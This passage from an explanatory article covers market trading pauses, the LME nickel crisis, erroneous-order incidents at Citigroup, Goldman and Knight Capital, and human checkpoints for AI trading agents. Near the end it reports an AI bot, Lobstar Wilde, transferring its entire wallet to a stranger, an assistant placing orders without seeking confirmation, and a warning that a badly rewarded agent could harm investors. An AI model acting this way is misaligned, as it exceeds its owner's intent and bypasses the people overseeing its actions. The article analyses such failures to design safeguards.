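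*How Effective are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2017) is the most detailed test. It studies the five-minute pauses introduced after the crash of May 2010. Nasdaq had 1,513 of them between June 2010 and June 2014. Hautsch and Horvath kept 195 that had enough trading before and after to measure, and matched them with 1,755 sharp price movements in the same stocks from January 2009 to May 2010, before the pauses existed. They compared how trading changed around each pause with how it changed around the earlier movements.

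After a pause, volatility was about twice as high as it would have been without one, and the effect lasted about 30 minutes. Volatility was also higher in the half hour before the pause, which is consistent with the magnet effect. The gap between buying and selling prices widened, which made trading more expensive. But the pauses tended to break the price trend, and the orders traders entered during a pause gave a useful indication of where the price would settle. The published version, *How effective are trading pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019), also concludes that the pauses cause extra volatility and don't calm the market.

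Some of the extra volatility in this comparison may come from larger price shocks rather than from the pauses. Until American exchanges began to change the rule in April 2013, a pause required a 10% movement within five minutes, whereas the earlier movements only had to exceed 5%.

Other researchers found that markets were calmer after a halt. Guillaumie and colleagues examined 10,000 shares, funds and other instruments on European exchanges from April to December 2016 and counted 8,896 automatic halts. Volatility was significantly lower after a halt, though trading again became more expensive. Halts begin when prices are moving fastest, so markets would probably calm somewhat even without one. The researchers also treated every halt alike because they lacked data on how each exchange had set its thresholds. Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, found that pauses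 in single stocks on the Tokyo Stock Exchange reduced volatility and made trading cheaper, especially for rarely traded stocks. The benefit was smaller for volatile stocks that had recently fallen, particularly when the whole market was falling and halts were most needed.

These results are hard to reconcile, and the rules differ between exchanges. The SEC introduced its pauses to different groups of stocks at different times, and Brogaard and Roshak used those differences in timing to show that having the rule made extreme price movements rarer and smaller. Their result and Hautsch and Horvath's can both be true, because a rule may prevent some crashes just by being in place and still make trading rougher around the pauses that do occur.

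The SEC's staff analysis of August 24, 2015 describes what happened when many single-stock pauses came at once. Share prices dropped sharply at the opening, and the exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 stocks and exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds that trade like shares. Of these pauses, 999 were in 327 exchange-traded products, or about three each. A fund's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it holds because dealers buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. They couldn't do this safely while trading in either was paused or had not yet opened. The S&P 500 fell 5.3% at its lowest, which was not enough to trigger the market-wide breaker. The analysis describes only one morning, with no comparison group and no human-decided halts.

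Researchers have also studied halts that officials call, but usually without comparing them with automatic ones. Hautsch and Horvath summarise two studies of American discretionary halts, which found higher volatility and trading costs for at least two hours afterwards. That is longer than the 30 minutes after an automatic pause, but officials often halt a stock because important news is coming, and the news itself would unsettle the price. *Why can't I trade?* (Marshall, Rogers and Zechman, 2018) examines how exchanges use their discretion. It reports that between 2012 and 2015, five or more halts occurred on 97% of trading days, with an average price movement of 11%.

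The closest to a direct comparison comes from Spain, where the stock exchange had both discretionary halts and automatic price limits. After halts, volatility stayed about the same and trading became cheaper. After prices hit the limits, both volatility and trading costs rose. This is only weak evidence for human decisions, because officials mostly stopped trading so that investors could absorb news, while the limits applied to any large price movement and restricted prices without stopping trade. None of these studies compares similar price shocks halted by a rule and by an official, which a fair test would require.

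### Nickel, March 8, 2022

The London Metal Exchange (LME) had automatic price bands that its staff could switch off. Dynamic bands limited the jump from one trade to the next, while wider static bands limited how far the price could move over a longer period. European law had required exchanges to have automatic controls on volatility since January 2018. The LME's trading staff treated the bands mainly as protection against mistyped orders and faulty trading software, and over several years they had got into the habit of suspending the bands when they blocked intentional trades. No written policy mentioned this practice. The account below follows the *Final Notice* (2025) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator.

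On Monday, March 7, the price of nickel for delivery in three months rose by about two-thirds. Russia, a major producer, had just invaded Ukraine. Traders who had bet on a fall were buying to limit their losses, which pushed the price up further. The exchange's clearing house, which guarantees trades, demands more cash from losing traders as prices move. That morning it called for a record $5.1 billion, and several firms paid late.

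The static band stopped trades that day for the first time in any metal, and the night staff in Hong Kong widened it from $2,350 to $6,000. Nickel trading in Shanghai had already halted automatically after a 12% rise. The staff asked London whether the LME should do something similar, and a colleague answered, "we don't do a circuit breaker at the LME I believe".

At 4 p.m. a special committee considered a price limit but decided against one, partly because its members expected the price to fall when trading reopened. Executives told the FCA that evening that they would continue to monitor the market and could suspend it. But they did not arrange for anyone to watch it overnight, and nobody told the Hong Kong staff about the committee's concerns. In the handover email, London staff told them that the bands might have to be removed again.

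Trading reopened at 1 a.m. London time. Until 7 a.m. the only people watching it were the trading operations staff in Hong Kong, normally two and sometimes one. They had learned to look for mistaken orders, faulty software and other technical problems, and had received some training on market abuse, but had not been taught that genuine trades alone could make a market disorderly. Only senior managers could decide whether the market was orderly and suspend it, and all of them were in London and off duty. The Hong Kong staff had the managers' telephone numbers but little guidance on when to call; one manager told the FCA that the exchange had not wanted to be "prescriptive".

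| London time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:22 a.m. | Hong Kong staff email that nickel is up 4% and that Shanghai has halted after a 15% rise; nobody monitors the mailboxes overnight |
| 4:49 a.m. | The price passes $60,000, and the staff suspend the price bands |
| 5:04 a.m. | They email operations managers about the suspension |
| About 5:30 a.m. | A board member wakes and sees the price on his phone |
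| 6:07 a.m. | He messages colleagues that trading should stop |
| 6:08 a.m. | The price reaches $101,365 |
| 6:33 a.m. | The price is back at about $80,000 |
| 7:30 a.m. | Senior managers meet and decide to suspend trading |
| 8:15 a.m. | The suspension begins |

The staff disabled the bands because they believed their job was to let genuine trades through. Traders were calling and emailing to complain about rejected orders, and the price was moving too fast for anyone to adjust the bands by hand. The staff knew the price might rise even faster without the bands but considered that a matter for the market. They never thought of calling London, because suspending the bands was an established practice and London had approved the idea the day before.

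With the bands off, the price rose $41,365 in 79 minutes. The static band had limited increases to $6,000 an hour, which would have allowed a rise of roughly $8,000 in the same time. At one point the price jumped $5,300 between trades eight seconds apart. The senior managers who dealt with the crisis that morning did not learn that the bands were off until a day or so later.

Even once the managers were awake, the exchange did not suspend trading until two hours and eight minutes after the board member's message. The managers met their deadline of 9 a.m., when firms would otherwise have had to pay about $19.7 billion in extra cash and several would probably have defaulted. But trading had continued at prices the exchange later rejected, so the late halt added to the trades it had to undo. That day it cancelled every nickel trade made since midnight, with a face value of about $13.4 billion.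 Two trading firms, Elliott and Jane Street, challenged the cancellation, but the High Court ruled it lawful, as Macfarlanes' *FCA fines London Metal Exchange in first enforcement action against RIE* recounts.

In March 2025 the FCA fined the LME £9.2 million, reduced from £13.2 million because the exchange settled early. It was the regulator's first such action against a British exchange. The FCA found that the LME lacked adequate controls over its price bands and adequate ways to alert senior managers to dangerous conditions. It also criticised the LME for taking more than two months to disclose that the bands had been switched off, though it did not allege deliberate deception.

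The London Metal Exchange accepted the findings and agreed that its handling of the bands had let the price rise faster. It stressed that the main cause was large private trades outside the exchange, which it couldn't see at the time, and that the FCA had not found that the bands could have prevented the disorder. Both points are accurate. The FCA named those trades as the largest driver of the volatility, and Clifford Chance's *FCA LME fine highlights disorderly market control weaknesses* (2025) notes that the FCA did not need to decide whether working bands would have prevented the disorder.

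The LME now has the automatic limit that its committee rejected. Nickel can't move more than 15% from the previous day's close, and the limit for aluminium and copper is 12%. The LME had never told traders that the static bands existed, but it now publishes a full account of its volatility controls, according to *LME fined for failing to hit the brakes in nickel crisis*.

If the limit had applied on both days, nickel could not have traded above about $38,000 on March 8, by a rough calculation. Traders who had bet on a fall would still have faced losses on their private contracts, and some of the buying would only have been postponed. LME managers had raised this objection on March 7, when they worried that prices would jump as soon as a halt ended. But a delay would have been valuable here because it would have given firms time to find cash and the exchange time to ask who held the large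 positions.

The LME's main mistake was how it divided authority. Two junior employees could remove the market's automatic limit without asking anyone, but only executives, who were asleep, could stop trading. It is safer to let night staff halt trading on their own and require a senior manager's approval to disable an automatic limit, so that the limit stays in place if the manager answers late.

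### Deciding when trading resumes

An automatic halt can leave the restart to a person. European exchanges typically respond to a sudden price movement by switching to an auction. Traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but nothing trades until software calculates the price at which the most orders would match. The auction ends at a random moment after a minimum time. If the resulting price would still be outside the permitted range, the exchange extends the auction until an employee ends it. Xetra, the electronic market in Frankfurt, has used this arrangement under the name "extended volatility interruption".

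As at other restart gates, a late decision usually does little harm, so the employee can take time to check for company news or a mistyped order before letting trading resume. Orders that build up during the halt also provide new evidence. In Hautsch and Horvath's American data, the prices implied by such orders settled soon after a pause started, so an employee who has already checked for errors may learn little more by waiting.

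A slow restart still has drawbacks, and they extend beyond the exchange that called the halt. Guillaumie and colleagues found that when the main exchange halted a share, trading in it almost stopped on smaller exchanges, which stayed open, because investors were waiting for the auction price. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA publishes supervisory briefing on the calibration of circuit breakers* (2023) reports that exchanges also choose quite different thresholds for the same instruments. One employee in Frankfurt may therefore, in effect, be holding up trading in a share that other exchanges consider fit to trade.

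American exchanges automated this step after August 2015. If the orders waiting at the end of a single-stock pause don't produce a price within the permitted range, the exchange extends the pause by five minutes and widens the range, repeating this until the orders produce a price within it. Trading can then resume without waiting for an employee, but the range can eventually widen enough to include a mistaken price if nobody corrects the order behind it.

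After the nickel crisis, the LME had to find out whether its members could pay their debts, which a widening price range could not determine. It kept the nickel market closed until March 16, 2022. Trading during Asian hours, when only the Hong Kong staff had been on duty, did not resume until March 2023.

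## Designing order confirmations and kill switches in trading firms

An exchange can halt a market only after bad orders have reached it. The firm sending the orders can stop them earlier, with limits and confirmation screens for each order and a kill switch that stops a whole trading system and usually cancels its open orders. If nobody responds to a confirmation request, the default should be to hold an order but to let a kill switch take effect, because an unapproved order can safely wait while a faulty system keeps trading.

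### Citigroup's $444 billion order, screen by screen

On May 2, 2022, a client's sale of share-index futures left Citigroup's London trading arm exposed to a fall in prices. A trader tried to offset part of that risk by selling $58 million of European shares. When the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks and large investment firms, fined Citigroup in May 2024, both published detailed accounts of the incident.

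At 8:54 a.m. the trader typed the order into a form with one box for the dollar value and another for the number of index units. They put 58 million, the intended dollar value, in the box for units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the form created 349 share orders worth $444 billion, more than 7,600 times that amount.

The trader then checked a field that normally displays the order's value. The price feed behind it was down, so the software used a default price of minus 1 and displayed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, this was the number the trader expected. The field was only repeating the trader's own entry, so it provided no independent check. Other fields on the screen showed the correct value, but the trader didn't check them.

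At 8:56 a window opened with 711 warnings in a single list, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five were hard blocks, which the trader could not override, and the other 646 were soft blocks, which they could. One button cancelled the whole order and another overrode every soft block at once. The trader clicked the override button without scrolling down. The warning about the order's total value was at the bottom of the list, and it gave no figure because price data was missing.

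The hard blocks removed 58 orders. A last window, headed "Final Trade Confirmation", listed the remaining 291 and their total value of about $196 billion. Unlike Hawaii's alert prompt, this window correctly showed what the user was about to send, but the trader still clicked "OK".

The orders then went to CitiSmart, Citigroup's electronic trading system, where an algorithm began selling the shares in small slices meant to be spread over the whole day. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside Britain had fallen to just over 4% below its previous close. The algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares in 13 countries by the time the trader cancelled the orders at 9:10, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

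### What the controls stopped

Accounts give two figures for the amount Citigroup blocked. The hard blocks in the order form stopped $248 billion. The FCA's press release gives $255 billion, which includes another seven orders worth $7 billion that CitiSmart refused because of missing data and closed markets. The remaining $189 billion of the $444 billion reached the algorithm. Neither figure includes the $163 billion of orders that CitiSmart suspended after it began executing them.

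| Control | Needs a person to act? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks on single orders | No | Stopped 58 orders, $248 billion |
| Soft blocks | Yes | Trader overrode all of them |
| Final confirmation | Yes | Trader approved $196 billion |
| CitiSmart's entry checks | No | Refused 7 orders, $7 billion |
| CitiSmart's suspensions | No | Stopped 242 orders part-way, $163 billion |
| Alerts about large orders | Yes | Nobody passed on any of the 284 |
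| Second monitoring team | Yes | Sent an email 20 minutes after the cancellation |
| Trader's own risk screen | Yes | Trader noticed at 9:07 and cancelled at 9:10 |

Automatic controls therefore stopped about 94% of the order by value, but they caught so much only because the mistake was so large. Each share order had a hard limit of $2 billion, but the basket as a whole had none, so a mistaken basket of $3 billion spread over the same shares would have passed every hard block.

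Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on whole baskets since 2013, which would have stopped the entire $444 billion basket. The London desk added one 11 days after the error and set it at $4 billion, the same as New York's. A mistaken $3 billion order, about 50 times what the trader meant to sell, would still get through. A tighter limit would block some genuine orders, but a second person could approve those, and the delay would do little harm.

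### Why monitoring was slow

At 8:48, because of planned leave, the desk that watched the firm's internal orders handed over to a team that normally watched orders from outside clients. The desk was understaffed and had been trying to fill a vacancy for a year.

The 284 alerts reached the team's screen within six seconds of the first sales. Each concerned an order above $25 million, and the screen linked them all to one desk and one trader, but nobody called the trader. As prices fell, the team answered clients' questions about the drop, telephoned other trading desks and searched the news for a cause. A second team watched for disorderly markets, but its software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The second team emailed the covering team at 9:31, received no answer and followed up four hours later.

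The trader found the error while checking whether a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. The risk screen showed a rapidly growing $800 million bet on falling prices, when it should have shown a position of about $1 billion that would gain if prices rose. Cancelling took several attempts. The algorithm sold about $100 million of shares a minute on average, so cancelling within two minutes would have limited the sales to about $200 million.

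### Redesigning the warnings

Citigroup had reason to distrust its soft blocks. In August 2020 its internal auditors reported that nobody monitored whether traders were right to override them. That November, another trader on the same desk closed a warning that had correctly reported unwanted price limits on an order. The trader said the warning appeared often because of problems with market data. The law firm Linklaters, in *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design*, suggested that the design may have habituated traders to dismissing the warnings.

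A better confirmation window would combine repeated warnings, reducing hundreds of lines about oversized orders to one line with a count, and put the total value at the top. Forcing traders to scroll through all 711 lines would probably just make them scroll faster. The window could also prompt the trader to type the intended dollar value again and compare it with the order. This check would have caught the Citigroup error, because the trader would have typed $58 million for a basket worth $444 billion.

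Order forms need a separate rule for missing data. Citigroup's form applied a soft block when the total was unknown, so the trader could override the block even though the check was not working. A hard block would be safer, but a failed price feed would then hold up every basket until someone found another price.

### Hard limits that staff can lift

A limit offers little protection if traders can change it without approval. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders changed the maximum size in an automated quoting system about 985 times without the required approval, and 31 of those changes raised it. The PRA found that the traders didn't know they needed permission.

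On August 20, 2013, a configuration error at Goldman Sachs turned provisional options orders into live ones, all priced at $1, and the firm sent about 16,000 of them to exchanges in less than an hour. According to the SEC (2015), Goldman had blocks that automatically shut off outgoing orders when it sent messages too quickly, but an employee lifted several of them. The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015) reports that he worked in a monitoring unit, "Mission Control", believed he had the authority to lift the blocks, and did so because no one objected.

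Goldman's blocks stopped the bad orders, but a person restarted them, as Enbridge's control room restarted its pipeline. Goldman had not properly explained its policy on the blocks to the staff responsible for them. The law firm Dorsey & Whitney puts the loss at about $38 million out of a potential $500 million. Exchanges cancelled or repriced many of the trades, but a firm can't count on that.

Silence from colleagues should not count as approval to lift a block. A safer rule would require a second person to state why the block had triggered before anyone could lift it. In this case the reason was visible in the orders, since thousands of different options had the same price.

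### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in American listed shares, had no automatic stop on the system that failed, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

In the days before August 1, a technician installing new software missed one of eight servers. That server still held an old trading function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that switched Power Peg on. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled a customer's order. Knight moved the counter in 2005 without testing the function again, and Power Peg no longer stopped when an order was filled.

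From about 8:01 a.m., Knight's systems sent a group of employees 97 automated emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and employees generally didn't read them when they arrived. Anyone who had looked into the first email would have had almost an hour and a half to find the server before the market opened at 9:30.

Power Peg sent out millions of orders to fill 212 customer orders that Knight had received before the open. When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that temporarily held trades the system couldn't match to a customer. But the account collected trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the new trades came from. Their monitoring screen showed positions but not the limits on them, and it raised no alarms. Under heavy trading it also fell behind and gave inaccurate figures.

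The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent orders. Over 45 minutes, the faulty trades built up positions of about $6.65 billion, or roughly $2.5 million a second. At that average rate, an automatic $2 million limit would have stopped trading within the first second. Knight knew how to build an automatic limit, because some strategies in one of its trading groups already shut down automatically when they passed preset profit-and-loss limits.

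Knight also had no instructions for when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians looked for the cause while the orders kept going out. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too. By the time the orders stopped, Knight had made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It lost over $460 million on them, an average of about $10 million per minute. It later paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

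### What the rules require

The market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, dates from November 2010 and applies to American brokers with direct access to exchanges. It requires them to have controls that block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, orders outside reasonable limits on price or size, and apparent duplicates. Each broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

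Although the rule doesn't mention kill switches, the SEC found that Knight had broken it by failing to link capital limits to order entry so that trading would stop when the firm reached them. A screen that a person must watch does not meet that standard. The SEC also faulted Knight for giving its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect.

The EU's equivalent is RTS 6, a technical standard for algorithmic trading that Britain kept after leaving the EU. It requires automatic limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends. A firm may let a blocked order through only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after its risk managers have checked the order and a designated person has authorised it, conditions that Goldman's employee would not have met.

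RTS 6 also requires "kill functionality", the ability to cancel all unexecuted orders immediately. The firm may let a person decide whether to cancel them. But if an algorithm repeats itself too many times, the system must switch off automatically until a designated employee turns it back on.

Monitoring systems must generate alerts within five seconds. Citigroup's alerts about large orders came almost that quickly, so faster alerts would have made little difference without someone ready to act on them.

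### The dispute over automatic kill switches

Supporters of automatic kill switches argue that people can't supervise systems as fast as Knight's, which made nearly 1,500 trades a second on average. The lessons that the law firm WilmerHale draws from the SEC's order in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* include controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

A smaller Citigroup incident shows how asking for permission can delay a halt. In May 2021 a fault caused the firm's order router to send about 600 orders a second for a single share. The exchange noticed the problem at 2:27 p.m. Citigroup's technical support staff then sought approval from a trading desk before cancelling the parent order, and the cancellation was complete at 2:45. By then the router had generated more than a million orders.

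Opponents reply that an abrupt stop can create a new risk. A dealer who has just sold options may need to buy shares at once to protect against a price rise. If a kill switch cancels the purchase, the options sale still stands, and the dealer has no working system to reduce the risk. In a fast market, a halt triggered by a false alarm could therefore cost the firm more than the fault the switch is meant to guard against.

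In May 2018, a Citigroup client wanted to move a large shareholding to the firm, which required equal buy and sell orders at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its size limit. Staff split the buy order and resent part of it, but did not see the rejected sell order until after the closing auction. The unmatched purchase of 2 million shares pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The automatic rejection was correct, but staff resent one order without the other because the monitoring system did not link them.

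Comparing the loss from delaying a necessary stop with the loss from an unnecessary one helps a firm decide when to ask a person. Suppose a fault costs $10 million a minute, as Knight's did on average, and a perfectly accurate confirmer takes three minutes. Each true alarm then costs an extra $30 million. If one alarm in ten is true, asking for confirmation saves money only if an unnecessary stop costs more than about $3.3 million. If one in 100 is true, the threshold falls to about $300,000. A sensitive alarm may therefore justify asking a person, while an extreme reading should stop the system automatically.

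### Staged limits

Staged limits apply this idea by strengthening the response as evidence of a fault grows. The amounts below are for an invented firm whose net exposure rarely exceeds $50 million. Net exposure is the value of what the firm owns minus the value of what it has sold short, while gross exposure is the sum of the two.

| Trigger | Automatic response | Person's task |
|---|---|---|
| Net exposure reaches $60 million | Alert the trader and a risk manager | Look for an error |
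| Net exposure reaches $80 million | Refuse orders that would increase it, but accept those that reduce it | Find the cause or approve a higher limit |
| Gross exposure reaches $500 million, or orders reach ten times the normal rate | Cancel all orders and disconnect the system | Hedge by another route and decide when to restart |

The middle stage addresses much of the objection about hedging, because the dealer can still reduce risk while the system blocks trades that would add to it. The last stage needs a different measure because faulty trades can offset one another. Knight's $3.5 billion of purchases and $3.15 billion of short sales left a net exposure of $350 million, about a twentieth of the gross figure.

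This arrangement works less well when the hedge is in a different product. Software needs a model to recognise that buying shares reduces the risk of an options position, and the model may be wrong. It also needs accurate position data. One part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this on to the part that was sending new ones. The last stage should therefore rely on a simple measure, such as a count of outgoing orders, that does not depend on the system it may have to stop. The firm also needs a second way to trade, such as an account with another broker, so that it can still hedge after a full stop.

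Limits can also become useless without anyone noticing. In March 2020 Citigroup staff raised the threshold for suspending an order from a 5% price movement to 15% because the pandemic had made markets volatile. Nobody reviewed the change for two years, and in May 2022 the control suspended only eight of the mistaken orders. Citigroup also had a check for duplicate orders, but a software bug had switched it off about four months before the 2021 router incident. The PRA criticised the firm for testing its controls one system at a time instead of following an order through every system. Sending an oversized order through a test copy of all the systems would show whether each limit still works and how long staff take to respond when one doesn't.

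## Placing human checkpoints on AI trading agents

An AI trading agent decides which orders to place based on an instruction in ordinary language, such as "keep a fifth of the account in one company's shares". If it misunderstands the instruction, the broker's software may not detect anything unusual in the orders. Because an agent may send hundreds of orders a day, the designer has to choose which ones to hold for a person to check.

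### Research at firms, orders in retail accounts

Professional trading firms have used machine learning for years, mostly to make predictions inside programs with fixed rules. They have been slower to let AI agents act. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. She drew on a review by an industry standards body and warned that this could change quickly.

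Firms can also decide against using a new model. A case study in the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a large international bank that built a machine-learning model for its trading business. In tests, the model did not consistently beat the simpler one it was meant to replace, and its training data did not represent the data it would process in use. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one.

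Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull all introduced AI trading agents for retail customers in 2026, according to the comparison site Finder. These customers have no risk managers or monitoring desk, and they may be at work or asleep while the agent trades.

Robinhood and Coinbase let customers connect an outside assistant, such as Claude or ChatGPT, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI systems use other services. One company then supplies the agent and another executes its orders. Either company could issue a confirmation request, and it matters a good deal which one does.

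### Who enforces the safeguards

| Platform | Where the agent trades | When a person approves |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | A separate account | Before each trade by default for agents built in its app; for outside agents, it depends on the customer's instructions |
| Coinbase | A separate portfolio or the main account | Depends on the AI app |
| Public | Inside the customer's Public brokerage account | Once, before the agent goes live |

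Robinhood launched its agentic trading service on May 27. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* (2026), an agent can read the positions and order history in all the customer's accounts but can trade only in an account that the customer opens and funds for it. If the agent only buys shares with the money in that account, the customer can't lose more than that money. But Robinhood warns that some complex options strategies can lose more than the original investment.

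Robinhood's product page, *Put institutional power to work*, advertises trade approvals that are on by default. Finder says this default applies to agents that customers build inside the app. An outside agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it not to ask. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists one tool that simulates an order and returns warnings, and another that places the order. The warnings help the customer only if the agent requests them and passes them on.

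Robinhood sends a notification to the customer's phone after each trade, and the customer can disconnect the agent with a tap, according to FX News Group's *Robinhood launches Agentic Trading and Agentic Credit Card*. Because customers review trades only after they happen, they can stop a series of bad trades but not the first one.

Coinbase has the most detailed limits. A customer can set a maximum value for each order and another for all orders in any 24 hours. Coinbase enforces both on its own servers, where neither the agent nor the customer's prompt can change them. If a limit applies and Coinbase can't value an order, it refuses the order. Citigroup's order form lacked this hard block when its price feed failed. The agent can still cancel orders at any time, and the limits don't apply to closing a position, so they don't stop a customer from getting out of a losing trade.

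These protections have gaps. Coinbase launched the service without the caps, promising them "soon", and there is still no cap on orders unless the customer sets one. A market order can also cost more than its estimated value, because the price may move before it is filled. Separate portfolios work only for ordinary crypto trading. A customer who wants an agent to trade US futures must give it access to the main portfolio.

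Whether a person confirms an AI agent's order on Coinbase can depend on which assistant places it. In Coinbase's tests over its MCP connection, Claude showed the order and asked for confirmation in the chat, whereas ChatGPT placed it in one step. Coinbase also found that weaker models sometimes ordered the wrong product, such as ether priced in dollars instead of ether priced in a digital token worth a dollar. It advises customers to tell the agent to ask for confirmation before placing an order.

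Instructing an agent to ask for approval before it places an order is a weak safeguard because it works only if the agent follows the instruction. An agent that has misread the customer's request may also describe the order wrongly when it asks for approval. A broker's own confirmation screen would show the order the broker received, and the agent couldn't skip it.

According to Finder's comparison, Public's customers approve each agent before it goes live and are responsible for checking its instructions. This suits a simple rule, such as buying $100 of a fund every Friday, because the customer can predict nearly everything the agent will do. It offers much less protection when the agent interprets news and chooses its own trades. The approval also becomes outdated if the agent's model, tools or instructions change, so any of these changes should require new approval.

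All five companies leave the risk of a bad trade with the customer. American investor insurance covers assets that go missing when a broker fails, but does not cover losses from an agent's mistakes.

### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

On February 22, 2026, an AI trading bot called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a small cryptocurrency tip to a stranger on the social network X but instead sent everything it held, worth about a quarter of a million dollars by the bot's own account. An OpenAI employee had built the bot a few days earlier, given it $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes", according to Finder. The bot did not run on any of the five retail platforms.

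Approval before activation would not have helped, since the owner had set the bot up and evidently wanted it to run. A notification or a kill switch would have come too late, because the money was lost in a single transfer, which the owner of a crypto wallet usually can't reverse.

A $500 cap on each transfer would have blocked a payment hundreds of times that size without waiting for human confirmation. The cap would have to apply to the dollar value, because a large payment counted in tokens can look reasonable to someone who doesn't know their price. It would also have to be enforced outside the bot, by the wallet or a service that signs its payments.

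Coinbase's design would have prevented the transfer in another way, because its agents have no tool for withdrawing crypto or cash. The one exception is a payment of up to about $5 to an approved data provider. A trading agent rarely needs to send money to strangers, so removing that ability rarely interferes with its work.

Human approval could also have worked if the screen had shown that the payment would empty the wallet. Someone who saw only the recipient and the number of tokens might well have approved it quickly. According to Finder, the mistake happened before anyone could react, which is a good reason to place the safeguard before the transfer.

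### When regulators want an agent to ask

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally, published draft guidance on AI in June 2026 and a final version on October 15. The guidance doesn't bind firms. The draft described its 12 practices as a "menu", but it directly addressed when an agent should wait for a person.

In the draft, the FSB suggested that firms define which actions an agent may never take and which need human approval, such as high-risk actions or steps outside the scope a person had set. It suggested that one or two people approve an agent's financial transactions above a certain value. It considered human approval of every decision suitable where accuracy matters more than speed, such as for a health insurance claim.

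The final version is firmer than the draft about triggers. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, and that more intensive oversight will be critical in higher-risk uses. Firms still have to choose the triggers themselves. The draft already based oversight on risk, tying it to an AI system's importance, autonomy, complexity and explainability.

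The FSB also removed a suggestion that firms adapt their staff controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". In the final text, it warns that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. This matters for approvals because a manager can usually expect an employee who has worked well for a year to keep doing so, but an agent may change much more abruptly. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the report's warning that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gets new tools or prompts.

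GFMA, a trade association for large financial firms, welcomed the FSB's efforts to promote a consistent approach across countries (GFMA, 2026). Firms still need different thresholds for human review, since a $100,000 order is routine at a large bank and alarming in a small retail account. But a firm that sets its own threshold can set it so high that review almost never happens. Requiring firms to record how often each threshold triggers a review, and how often the reviewer refuses approval, would make this easier to spot. The FSB draft similarly suggested that firms investigate cases where people consistently approve whatever an agent recommends.

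Breeden doubted that people could realistically oversee every action an agent takes, and said that more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability may be necessary. If an agent places 400 orders a day and each takes five minutes to review, reviewing one day's orders takes more than 33 hours. Her argument doesn't rule out requiring human approval for the few orders that could do the most damage.

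Human checkpoints are easier to justify for payments than for trades. A late payment may incur a fee or annoy a supplier, but a payment to the wrong person can be impossible to recover. The FSB draft proposed restricting agents' direct access to payment systems, so that a person would have to carry out the payment. The drawback is that the agent could no longer pay for things while its owner is busy, which is the main attraction of many shopping agents.

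*FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Britain's FCA asked firms to consider whether they should accept payments instructed by an AI agent, or from a digital wallet that an agent controls, and what liabilities this could create. The FCA also said firms should work out how to tell that they are dealing with an agent and what its owner has allowed it to do. It holds a regulated firm and its senior managers responsible whether the firm built the AI system or bought it.

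American regulators have mostly applied existing rules. According to Finder, FINRA, which oversees brokers, warned in its 2026 regulatory report that an autonomous agent with a badly designed reward could pursue results that harm the investor, and it expects brokers to supervise these tools. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, reminded firms in a December 2024 staff advisory that their existing duties still apply when they use AI. Neither position settles who must supervise an agent that a customer brings from another company. A House committee asked the SEC about this in June 2026, and Finder knew of no public reply when it published its comparison.

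The FSB draft lists IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, among the bodies that have issued AI-specific guidance, and cites IOSCO publications from 2025 and 2026.

### Does Article 14 of the EU AI Act apply?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight only of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Annex III lists most high-risk uses. For private financial services, it covers systems that assess a person's creditworthiness, except those that detect fraud, and systems that assess risk and set prices for an individual's life or health insurance. It doesn't list trading, although some software vendors tell trading firms that Article 14 requires human oversight of their systems.

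An AI system can also count as high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one. Trading software doesn't fit that description either, so the vendors' claim is wrong for an agent that only buys and sells investments. A broker's use of AI to decide whether an individual may borrow money to trade could still fall under Annex III.

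Even for high-risk systems, Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The system's design must let people understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The European Commission can amend Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, so trading could be added later. For now, an EU firm that lets an agent place orders should look first to the existing rules on algorithmic trading, which require automatic limits and kill switches.

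### A design for one agent

Suppose a small investment firm gives an agent a $1 million account, of which $600,000 is in shares. The agent sends about 400 orders a day. The firm enforces these rules in software that the agent can't change:

| Situation | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
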